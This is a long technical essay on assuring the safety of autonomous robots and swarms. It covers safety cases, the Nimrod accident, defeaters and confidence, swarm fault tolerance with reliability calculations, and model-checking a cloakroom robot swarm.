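Safety researchers at York summarised what software safety standards have in common as five principles. Developers should write safety requirements that address the software's part in each hazard. They should preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into details, and show that the software satisfies them. They should find and control any hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. The greater the risk, the more confident they should be that they have done all of this. Each principle is harder to follow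 when a robot makes its own decisions using a trained network.

The first difficulty is writing adequate requirements. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what its specification requires.

One weak point of the safety case is the operating domain, which may be too complex and changeable to describe fully. In a city, a driverless car encounters road users of many sizes and speeds, and people may behave differently once they get used to driverless cars. Another is the system itself, which combines several kinds of sensor with complicated software and may change as it learns. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine, including decisions that call for interpretation or ethical judgement. For example, an autonomous hospital cart that meets a confused patient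 wandering at night may wait for the patient to move out of its way, whereas a porter would call a nurse.

Burton and colleagues point out that for a car driving in a city without a backup driver, the specification has to determine what the car does in every situation, including those where it can't reach a completely safe state. They consider a complete specification of the urban environment impossible.

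A neural network can learn from examples what nobody can write down, but this makes the intent behind a requirement difficult to trace. What the network classifies as a person depends largely on the labelled pictures used to train it. If none of them shows someone crawling, a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will not notice the omission.

It is also harder to show that the software satisfies the requirement. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign. Developers must show that the network's learned behaviour matches an intention they never fully specified. I don't expect a longer test report alone to settle that.

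A robot can behave dangerously even when no part is broken, as with the cart on a wet floor. Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that traditional analysis can miss this because it looks for faulty components. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, uses the term "triggering conditions" for situations that lead to such behaviour, such as lighting in which a camera performs poorly. Developers are supposed to find these conditions, deal with them, and then argue that few unknown ones remain, but the standard gives no guidance on how to quantify "few". Burton and McDermid think some unknown conditions are inevitable in complex systems, so they want systems that can also cope with events nobody foresaw.

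Together, these problems make it harder to match confidence in a safety case to the risk. Burton and McDermid list doubts about the evidence, the reasoning, and whether the top claim was the right one to make. Even a sound argument can go out of date as the robot, its surroundings and people's expectations change.

Developers can narrow the semantic gap by limiting the tasks and conditions a machine has to handle. Burton and colleagues mention cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of motorway and never overtake, or only in parts of a city with very detailed maps. A hospital could similarly keep its cart out of the corridor during visiting hours. Such limits make the machine less useful. Developers can also check a network's output against other sensors, but this requires more components.

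### What regulators want to see for inspection robots

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment, met researchers and engineers in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what the participants thought a safety case should contain. These are opinions from one workshop, not test results, but some came from people whose organisations judge safety cases.

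The railway example was a wheeled robot that patrols beside a track and looks for landslips and overgrown plants. Participants wanted the safety case to show that the robot would not stray into areas where trains run. They also wanted the case to address theft and trespassers, whom human operators can often manage better. The lack of established benchmarks would complicate approval.

In the nuclear example, a small robot photographs the inside of a room that contains radioactive material. The participants wanted to limit the safety claims to the autonomous parts, use proven technology where possible, and include hardware measures that compensate for software errors. They worried that mapping errors could lead the robot to miss an inspection. The robot could then contribute to an accident without touching anything, because people would rely on an inspection that never took place.

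In the underwater example, two robots inspect the poles of a pier and pinch them with grippers to test their condition. The safety case would have to show that the robots can cope with different conditions inshore and offshore, and that their performance does not decline over many repetitions. If a robot has a fault or a low battery, it returns to the surface automatically. Surfacing is a sensible safe state in an empty harbour, but less so when a boat is passing overhead.

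Participants thought that making a firefighting drone autonomous would reduce human error but raise new concerns about its decisions in uncertain surroundings. They wanted the safety case to cover unsafe decisions as well as technical failures.

Across the four examples, the participants wanted evidence about how robots perceive, decide and recover from failure without human supervision. They also wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the robot's function, but the report gives no scale for this. Abeywickrama and colleagues hope to help developers with reusable templates, which could save time and spread good practice, although the history of safety cases shows that templates also carry a risk.

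### Arguments written to persuade

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Sujan and colleagues cite her work, among other studies, to support their point that there was little evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators.

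The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for it with a team from the Ministry of Defence. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official review's findings that the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

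Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls from leading the Nimrod review that nobody at the base that operated the aircraft had helped to write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where fuel was close to hot pipes.

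The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. It also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft and 14 lives, according to an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The Nimrod is therefore evidence that a bad safety case can give false comfort, but it does not support an objection to careful ones.

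Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would argue that the risks are under control instead of assuming that the system is safe. He wanted them to be short, and he wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to have a major role in writing them. In the hospital, that would mean involving the cleaners and porters. He also warned about GSN diagrams several yards long, whose complexity can impress readers without improving the argument, and about cases that follow the same format every time, which can happen when authors fill in a template without thinking.

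Independent challenge is the other common remedy. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who observed that a safety case needs someone able to criticise it as well as someone to write it, and that the critic is too often missing. But having an independent adviser is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had one, the defence technology company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

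It is hard to say how well these reforms work. Haddon-Cave notes that, several years before the Nimrod fire, an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had criticised bureaucratic safety cases written by outside consultants. Britain's Military Aviation Authority now includes a chapter on the pitfalls in its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, but the earlier criticism did not prevent them in the Nimrod safety case.

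### The hazard that nobody listed

Even an honest and careful team can miss a hazard. For example, a frail patient on Ward 4 might lean on the parked cart for support. If the cart then received a delivery request and drove off, the patient could fall. The scanner would detect nothing because nobody was in the cart's path. The claims about stopping, fire doors and falling loads may all be true and supported by good evidence, but the argument fails because it wrongly assumes that the team identified all credible hazards.

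In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to make such weaknesses harder to overlook. They ask people who write safety cases to make their reasoning deductive wherever possible, so that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. The cart's argument fails this test because controlling three hazards guarantees a safe cart only if there are no others. The team has to state that assumption as a claim and support it. It might cite a hazard workshop with nurses, or accident reports from other hospitals.

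Bloomfield and Rushby also ask authors to search systematically for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and to record how they answered them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a logged test in which the cart took 1.3 metres to stop. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as every braking trial having used new tyres. Authors can go further and write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. Doing so directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

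A team might not have thought of the leaning patient. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, observe that the search for defeaters still lacks structure. They sorted real examples into seven broad categories that other teams can use as a starting point. Such a list reminds people of the kinds of mistake others have made but, like a standard, helps less with a new kind of robot. Asking a nurse to spend an hour with the cart might help more, at little cost.

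### How much confidence is enough

Suppose the cart's safety case depends on ten claims that must all be true, and the team is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%. If at most one can be false, the ten 5% doubts add up, and the probability is 50%. The team's overall confidence could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the claims are related, which is usually unknown. The 95% is also usually a judgement, and even a long record of test miles leaves some doubt.

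Supporters of Assurance 2.0 accept much of this objection. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes the "calculus of confidence" as still a research topic. In many situations, engineers deal with the defeaters until they judge that none raises significant doubt, then call their confidence "adequate".

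Some doubts survive this process, and someone has to accept them before the system can go into service. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through an example from computer security, the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. The evidence for this claim has a defeater, but the paper assumes for illustration that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns how quickly the monitoring detects an attack, not whether it detects it. Assurance 2.0 then allows assessors to leave the doubt out when they weigh the evidence.

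The same distinction makes sense for the cart. Since the limit is one metre, doubt about whether the cart needs 0.80 or 0.85 metres to stop is minor. Doubt about whether its camera recognises people on the floor matters more. Most doubts probably fall between these two. The method sets no dividing line, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves practitioners to propose thresholds that suit the system and the risks of deploying it.

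## Why safe robots can make an unsafe group

The safety case for the hospital cart covers one cart. If the hospital buys ten, repeating the argument for each cart doesn't show that the group is safe, because some hazards arise only when several carts share a corridor. A swarm is even harder to assess, since the customer buys it for what the robots do together.

### Three claims about emergence

*Emergent behaviour* is group behaviour that nobody programmed into any member and that arises from interaction among the members and their surroundings. Bjerknes and Winfield describe an example in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. Ten small laboratory robots called e-pucks travel together towards an infrared beacon, although no single robot can tell where the beacon is. Each has a sensor that detects only whether the beacon's light reaches it, and other robots can block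 that light. A robot turns away from neighbours that come too close, and turns towards the middle of the group if it hasn't had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds. Robots in the light keep slightly more distance than robots in the shade, so the front of the group edges towards the beacon and the rest follow. This takes at least five robots, and a group of two or three makes no progress.

People who call such behaviour emergent often conflate three claims: that no single robot's program contains it, that it is hard to predict, and that it is impossible to predict even in principle.

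By definition, no single robot's program contains the group's emergent behaviour. A reviewer could read every line of an e-puck's code without finding an instruction to go to the beacon, so someone has to write requirements for the group and test the group against them. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), who present an assurance process for swarms, describe this as a challenge for safety assurance. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, argue that a design error at the level of the swarm can only be an error in the specification, because the group's behaviour has no implementation of its own. That seems too strong, because a team can specify the right group behaviour and still choose local rules that fail to produce it.

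The behavior of a group of robots is hard to predict mainly because their situations can combine in so many ways. If each of ten robots can be in 100 different situations, the group can be in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which is too many for anyone to test them all.

There is little reason to think that a group's behaviour is impossible in principle to predict when its robots run known programs. Winfield (2015), in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, describes a model of robots that search for items, carry them home and rest. The modellers used geometry to estimate how likely a robot is to move from one activity to another, and turned these probabilities into equations for the average number of robots doing each. They checked the equations against a simulation calibrated on real robots, then used them to tune the robots' rules. Dixon, Fisher and Zeng analysed swarms with temporal logic, a formal language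 for statements such as "the robots will eventually regroup", which software can check against a model of the swarm. Because chance plays a part in most swarms, a model cannot predict exactly where a given robot will be in an hour, but it can give the probability that the exit will be blocked if it represents the robots and the building well enough.

The main obstacle to assuring the safety of a swarm is therefore the difficulty of predicting its behavior. Prediction is possible in principle, and without that possibility no amount of evidence could support a safety case. The evidence must concern the group and is difficult to gather, and it is harder to gather when robots learn or change shape in service.

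### Why safety does not carry over to the group

Some safety properties carry over from individual carts to the group. If no cart ever touches a person, the group never does, because the property concerns each cart separately. Properties that depend on the carts' positions relative to each other do not necessarily carry over.

Suppose the corridor is 2.4 metres wide, each cart is 0.6 metres wide, and a bed needs 1.2 metres to get past. One stationary cart leaves 1.8 metres, so it would pass any sensible test for obstruction. If a nurse steps into the corridor and three carts stop for her side by side, they leave only 0.6 metres, and the bed behind them is stuck. Each cart has entered its safe state by stopping, as its safety case promises, but together the stopped carts create a hazard. The nurse may even wait for the carts to move while they wait for her.

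Winfield and colleagues foresee this problem in their risk assessment of an imagined courier swarm. They want each robot to stop when a collision threatens, and they also warn that the robots might gather on roads or at hospital entrances.

Something similar happened to Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, quotes Waymo as saying that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead lights. But Stanford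 CIS also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent.

The robotaxi backlog could also occur in a swarm, or in any other group of robots that shares a helper. If each robot needs help once an hour and each request takes one minute, one person can just keep up with 60 robots. If a power cut makes every robot ask once every ten minutes, the same 60 robots need six hours of help every hour. A trial with one robot wouldn't reveal this problem, because that robot would need only six minutes of help an hour even during the power cut.

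### Asking each question twice

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm. Four concern the ethics of the use, compliance with the law, whether anyone can analyse failures afterwards, and whether users can prevent unwanted behaviour, while the other six form three pairs.

| Subject | Question about one robot | Question about the swarm |
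|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Can a robot harm people, animals or the environment? | Can the emergent behaviour harm them? |
| Behavioural harm | Can a robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe? | Can a failure of the emergent behaviour make it unsafe? |
| Security | Can someone hack a robot? | Can someone subvert the emergent behaviour? |

Hunt and Hauert apply the list to an imagined swarm of 100 "bubblebots", small floating robots that light up to show where a harbour is polluted. Each bubblebot has to be too small to damage a boat and too big for a seabird to swallow. A hundred of them could still damage a boat by collecting in one place, or disturb the feeding habits of the wildlife, so the designers would add a rule against crowding. A single robot with a flickering light might worry people on the quay, but a failure of the whole swarm could leave pollution undetected. An attacker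 might also mislead the swarm without hacking any robots, by dropping a fake pollutant into the water.

In the table, the swarm question about physical harm covers behaviour that works as intended. For example, a hundred bubblebots that spread out perfectly could still discourage birds from eating. The question about behavioural harm covers a swarm that fails at its task. An assessor needs to ask both, because a test showing that the swarm does its job answers only the question about behavioural harm.

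Hunt and Hauert describe their exercise as theoretical, and their list sets no pass mark. An engineer can also answer every question confidently and be wrong. But because the questions come in pairs, a manufacturer can't offer a test report on one robot as the answer for all of them. In the hospital case, the swarm question about physical harm would probably have led someone to draw three carts in a corridor. Hunt and Hauert note that warehouse robots might block exit routes.

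### Are swarms robust by nature?

In their 2025 article, Winfield and colleagues write that a swarm's robustness "comes for free". The robots are interchangeable, the group can lose some of them and keep working, and there is no central controller whose failure would stop everything. This view is common among swarm researchers and partly right.

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined how faults in individual robots affect a swarm. They used a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out what each failure does to the whole. Their robots used short-range radio to stay together while moving to a beacon and surrounding it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. They considered six faults in a robot and five behaviours of the group. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group, nine had a minor effect and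 six had a serious effect.

All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer travel but was otherwise working. The robots in this swarm stay together by regularly broadcasting their presence. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and few of its other neighbours are still in contact with that neighbour, it turns round to avoid leaving the swarm. A robot with dead motors and a working radio keeps broadcasting, so the others keep turning back and the swarm is held in place. Total failure is the worst fault for a single robot, but it was the least serious for the group, because a robot without power stops broadcasting and the others drive round it.

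Six serious cases out of 30 may understate the risk, because the figure counts combinations without allowing for how often each occurs. Winfield and Nembrini think the motor drive is probably the least reliable part of the robot, which would make the most damaging fault fairly common.

They also rated severity by whether the swarm could still do its task. A robot that can no longer sense obstacles counts as a minor problem because the others avoid it, although it may run into things. A robot that loses its radio and wanders off also counts as minor. In a hospital, either fault could injure someone. An assessor would need to rate the same 30 combinations again, this time for harm to people.

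### Half-failed robots do more damage than dead ones

Bjerknes and Winfield tested the anchoring effect on their ten e-pucks. They induced failures in one or two robots, running each case ten times, and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of the failed robots, which they call the self-repair time. The baseline is the time the swarm would take to leave a robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm down.

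| Failure | Mean self-repair time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no slowing | 328 | 174 |
| One robot dead | 387 | 132 |
| Two robots dead | 453 | 172 |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 | not given |

A dead robot added 59 seconds and a half-failed one added 551, but the runs varied a lot. With ten runs per case, the 59-second gap has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 69 seconds, so one dead robot may have made no difference. The 551-second gap is almost four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

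Two partially failed robots stopped the swarm in four of the ten runs. The mean of 1,279 seconds probably understates the effect of the failures, because it can hardly include runs in which the swarm never got away. In the six successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

A bigger swarm has more spare robots, but here it does worse. The swarm's diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots, N, and its speed falls by the same factor. To get clear of a failed robot, the swarm has to travel half its diameter on average. The self-repair time t is therefore proportional to N:

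t = S·N

Ten robots took 879 seconds, which gives S = 87.9 seconds per robot, so a swarm of 40 needs nearly an hour to get clear of a failed robot. A larger swarm also has more breakdowns in that hour. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that each robot fails once every eight hours on average, and that the swarm can free itself as long as at least 90% of its robots work. For 40 robots, the model predicts more than four failures before the swarm gets clear of the first, and the swarm can tolerate only four. Its reliability is about 0.5. If each robot fails only once every 24 hours on average, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

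These figures are rough, because the eight hours come from records of 13 robots of other makes and the 90% comes from trials with only ten e-pucks. Bjerknes and Winfield admit that the limit might differ for larger swarms, but they point out that a single counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default.

### The failure mode determines the arithmetic

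Engineers often describe a group with spare members using a *k-out-of-n* model, in which the system works as long as at least k of its n parts do. If each part works with probability p, independently of the others, the reliability R is

R = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly i parts work. Suppose there are ten robots, each works with probability 0.9, and any five can do the job. R is then about 0.99985, so the group fails about once in 6,800 missions, compared with once in ten for a single robot.

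If instead any failed robot holds back all the others, the swarm works only when all ten robots do, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With 100 robots the probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about one in 38,000, whereas a swarm of 100 that needs only 50 working robots would practically never fail. The individual robots are equally reliable in both swarms, and the only difference is how a failed robot affects the others.

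Real robots fail in both ways. Suppose each robot works with probability 0.9, fails completely with probability 0.09, and gets stuck but stays powered on with probability 0.01. If one stuck robot is enough to stop the swarm, the chance that the swarm of ten fails rises from about 0.015% to 9.6%, almost entirely because of the rarer fault.

Winfield and Nembrini use a simpler formula for the same effect, in which a robot sticks with probability p₁ and dies with probability p₆:

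R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

This is the probability that no robot is stuck, minus the probability that all of them are dead. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, reliability peaks at about 0.996 for between three and four robots and falls to 0.90 for a swarm of 100. Winfield and Nembrini attach a "health warning" to the result. The formula also assumes that a single surviving robot can do the job, which isn't true of a swarm that needs five. The direction of the result is still right, because when one stuck robot can stop the group, adding a robot also adds a way for the group to fail.

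All these formulas assume that robots fail independently, but robots can also fail together. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a single outage affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars, many of which stopped in the middle of the road. A decentralised swarm has no control centre to fail in this way, but robots that run identical software share every bug in it. If one shared fault disables the whole swarm in one mission out of 1,000, the five-out-of-ten swarm fails about once in 870 missions instead of once in 6,800, and adding spare robots does not reduce the risk from that fault.

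An assessor therefore can't choose a formula until somebody has worked out how the robots fail. A manufacturer that quotes 0.99985 without a failure analysis has assumed that they fail in the most favourable way.

### Finding the faulty robot

Millard (2016) notes that adding more robots can't solve the problems that partially failed robots cause. He proposes that robots detect faults in each other, using internal models of how a robot should behave. Bjerknes and Winfield had called for something like an immune system, which would have to recognise a faulty robot and keep it from harming the group.

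One simple way to detect a failed robot is a heartbeat, a regular radio or light signal whose absence means the robot has failed. But as *Bugs with Features* (2025) explains, a robot that can't move but keeps broadcasting may go undetected, and this is the kind of robot that holds a swarm in place. In the paper's method, robots instead watch their neighbours and treat those that move too slowly as faulty. This needs no cooperation from the faulty robot, but judging a neighbour's speed by vision alone is difficult, especially for a robot that is itself moving.

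Faults that come and go are harder to detect. A loose connector, for example, might stop a motor for a few seconds and then let it run again. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) reports that earlier detection methods assume faults are permanent and would probably react too slowly to intermittent ones. It also reports that no existing swarm method focused on detecting intermittent faults and recovering from them.

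Many faults develop gradually, so robots can also act before anything breaks. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes maintaining worn robots before they can hinder the others. In almost all the cases tested, this did at least as well as waiting for faults to appear.

Impressive demonstrations of fault tolerance often use an easy kind of fault, in which the failed robot drops out of the group. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), swarms reorganised themselves after permanently losing up to two-thirds of their robots. The experimenters remotely triggered some of the failures in real robots, and a flying robot that "failed" landed at once. The tests also included a harder challenge, temporary losses of communication or vision across the whole system. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) describes fault tests in foraging,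 passing through a corridor, and search and rescue, and the failures in the foraging and rescue tests also take robots out of the working group. A certifier who reads that a swarm survived the loss of half its members should ask whether any of the lost robots were still transmitting.

A simpler remedy is to make a partly failed robot switch itself off, as Hunt and Hauert's bubblebots would if a motor or sensor broke. This replaces the most damaging kind of fault with the least damaging, provided the robot detects the fault. In the hospital, a cart that has switched itself off no longer holds the others back, but it still takes up 0.6 metres of the corridor.

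## A worked assessment of a robot swarm

Researchers in Bristol have tried to assess a swarm as a whole, using a public cloakroom as their example. Guests hand in their jackets, and the robots store them in small boxes and bring them back. Each box sits on a low platform called a carrier. To move a box, a robot drives under the carrier, lifts it and heads for the delivery area. Because the robots work among the public, the main safety concerns are collisions and blocked fire exits.

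*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for assuring the safety of such a swarm and gives example requirements for the cloakroom. In a later study, Abeywickrama and colleagues use mathematical models, simulations and real robots to check a swarm of five robots against two safety requirements.

### The six stages of AERoS

AERoS adapts AMLAS, the York guidance on machine learning, and treats emergence, rather than learning, as the main difficulty. The team first sets the scope by describing the building, the robots and what the swarm should achieve, and lists group-level hazards, such as robots blocking an important path. Each robot has only the data from its own cameras and laser sensors and what nearby robots send over Bluetooth. The team also traces how a failure in one robot can affect its neighbours and then the whole swarm, although Abeywickrama and colleagues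 admit that the real sequence is hard to separate into distinct events.

The team then turns the hazards into numerical requirements. It sets limits for a swarm with no faulty robots, for a swarm with some faulty robots, and for the worst performance it will accept.

The data stage determines what the tests must include. Simulations must cover each kind of failure and floor, with equal numbers of runs in each test environment. Definitions must be exact, so a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.

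The designers wait until this stage to look for local rules that produce the desired group behaviour. They can write these rules by hand, borrow them from nature or evolve them with a program.

The team chooses a verification method to suit each requirement. A jammed wheel is easier to test on a robot or in a simulation than to describe mathematically, while a probabilistic model is well suited to estimating how long robots stand still.

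In the last stage, the team installs the behaviour on the real robots. It writes down where it expects reality to differ from the tests, then tries the swarm in realistic settings, with a way to shut down every robot at once. For the cloakroom, the setting could be a controlled storage area where the robots can't get in the way of the emergency services.

Each stage ends with a filled-in argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, and the six patterns together form the swarm's safety case. If the team finds a problem, it returns to an earlier stage. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave a worked example of the whole process to future work, so the cloakroom illustrates the stages but does not yet have a complete safety case.

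### Where the thresholds came from

These are some of the requirements for the cloakroom:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Speed near a guest | Below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres |
| Speed near a trained worker | Below 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres |
| Collisions above 0.5 metres per second | Fewer than one a day with healthy robots, fewer than two with faulty ones |
| Robots standing still for over 10 seconds outside the delivery area | Fewer than 10% of the swarm at any time, with a looser limit of 20% |
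| Approaches within 2 metres of a person | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds for the whole swarm |
| Complete communication failure in 10% of the robots | Less than 0.1% more high-speed collisions, less than 10% more stationary robots |

Abeywickrama and colleagues say they based the requirements on the hazards, the available assessment metrics, and what is realistic for these robots. An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team tried out all but one in a simulated copy of its laboratory. One requirement still contains a small error: it limits the robots' acceleration to "4m/s", which is a speed.

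They do not derive the individual numbers. It makes sense that guests get a lower speed limit and a wider margin than trained workers, but the explanation doesn't mention injury data or the accident record of cloakrooms with human staff. The limit of 0.25 metres per second is therefore an informed judgement by people who know the robots, and someone would still have to show that it is safe.

In a swarm of five, one robot is 20% of the total, so both limits on stationary robots forbid even one and have the same effect. The requirements on communication failure involve 10% of the swarm, which would be half a robot, so testing them takes a swarm of at least ten.

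The 0.1% limit on extra collisions is too strict for anyone to check. If a healthy swarm averages one high-speed collision every two days, a 0.1% increase would mean one extra collision in 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

The limit on approaches may be impractical. If returning each jacket brings a robot within 2 metres of its owner, a limit of nine approaches in 1,000 seconds lets the swarm return about 32 jackets an hour. At that rate, a single swarm would take about an hour and a half to return jackets to 50 guests, and almost 13 days for 10,000 guests, the largest event the designers have in mind.

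Other requirements restrict the operating domain. The swarm may operate only on a dry floor, although people are most likely to bring coats on wet nights, and only where people carry devices that send their location to the robots. The device requirement is the only one that the team did not validate in simulation, and the speed limits near people probably depend on it. If the device is a phone and a guest leaves it in a jacket pocket, the robots will slow down near the jacket instead of near the guest.

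The numbers are only examples, and a customer would be expected to revise them. Specifying numbers is still useful, because this arithmetic would be impossible with a requirement that the swarm be "reasonably careful".

### What a model checker does

Model checking tests a rule against every possible behaviour of a simplified system. Engineers describe every state the system can be in and every way it can move from one state to another. A program then starts from the initial states and follows every possible change until it finds no new states. Each run of a simulation follows only one sequence of changes.

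Suppose the rule is that no robot ever enters the area in front of the fire exit. If the program finishes without finding a position that breaks the rule, it has proved the rule for that model. If it finds one, it prints a *counterexample*, a sequence of moves that ends with a robot in front of the exit. Engineers can replay this sequence to see what went wrong. A probabilistic model checker also calculates how likely the rule is to fail.

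The difficulty is the number of states the swarm can be in. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues put their robots on a small grid. With 8 by 8 squares, four headings and two modes of movement, one robot has 8 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 512 possible states. Three robots have 512³, or about 134 million, and tracking whose turn it is to move can raise this to 2.8 billion. For 40 robots, a typical size in simulations of this kind of swarm, the number of states would have 109 digits.

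### Earlier attempts to prove that a swarm works

*Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) describes in formal logic a swarm whose robots turn round when they lose radio contact with their neighbours. The desired property was that every robot would be in contact with another one again and again, forever. To keep the problem manageable, the paper assumes that the robots move on a grid and leaves out collision avoidance. It outlines how a proof might go but does not complete one.

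Winfield and colleagues also noticed that a stronger version of the property, in which every robot has several neighbours, would still hold if the swarm split into separate groups, so proving it would not establish that the swarm stays together.

Dixon and colleagues later ran a model checker on the same kind of swarm, with two or three robots. The result for the same algorithm depended on how they modelled time. When the robots took turns to move, even two robots could lose each other permanently. When they all moved at once, two robots passed on every grid the team tried. The team had expected a model with independent timing to be more realistic, but concluded that simultaneous movement was closer to the truth, because real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times during each step. That argument is reasonable, but it is still a judgement, and the verdict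 depended on it.

With three robots, the swarm failed even when all of them moved simultaneously. In one counterexample, a robot heads away from the other two, notices that it has lost them and turns round. It then follows them at the same speed and never catches up. This was a known flaw in the algorithm, and the researchers saw the same behaviour in a separate simulation.

The result also shows that a property proved for n robots may not hold for one more or one fewer, a problem raised in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). Here the property held for two robots but failed for three. The survey describes work on swarms whose size is unknown at design time, but ordinary model checking must be repeated for each size. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that in one line of research, which used models very close to the real controller, model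 checking was feasible for fewer than four robots.

Researchers can check larger swarms by counting how many robots are doing each activity instead of tracking each robot. Suppose each of five cloakroom robots is doing one of six things. A model that tracks each robot has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations, while one that records only the counts has 252. For 100 robots, the first figure has 78 digits and the second is about 97 million.

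Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, used this method to analyse swarms of 100 to 500 robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. For swarms of 100 to 200, they calculated a probability of 0.99 that at least ten robots would be searching at any time after the first 2,000 seconds. But the model leaves out collision avoidance and rounds fractions of a robot to whole numbers. It also doesn't record where the robots are, so it can't be used to assess whether they would block a door.

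### Four kinds of evidence about a fire exit

The cloakroom study also uses a counting model, but adds information about location from simulations. Abeywickrama and colleagues mark out a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of the fire exit, which no robot may ever enter. An amber zone 50 centimetres wide surrounds it and may never contain more than one robot. AERoS mentions blocked paths as a hazard, but its example requirements include no such rule. The study takes its other requirement, the 10% limit on stationary robots, directly from AERoS.

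All the tests use the same arena, 3.7 metres square, with five robots and three carriers. The robots start in the delivery area opposite the exit and wander at random until they find a carrier. Each run lasts 200 seconds.

The team ran a simple simulation 1,000 times, for a total of about 56 hours of simulated operation. In it, the robots recognise every object correctly and carriers disappear once delivered. A more detailed simulation, which the team ran ten times, adds gravity, friction and sensor noise, keeps delivered carriers on the floor, and uses the same code as the real robots. The team then ran the real robots five times, for less than 17 minutes in total. Cameras around the arena recorded the real robots' positions so that errors in the robots' sensors could not distort the results.

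The remaining evidence comes from PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The model covers six activities: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding an obstacle during each of these. It also records whether a robot is in the red or amber zone at each timestep. The team checked about 55 properties.

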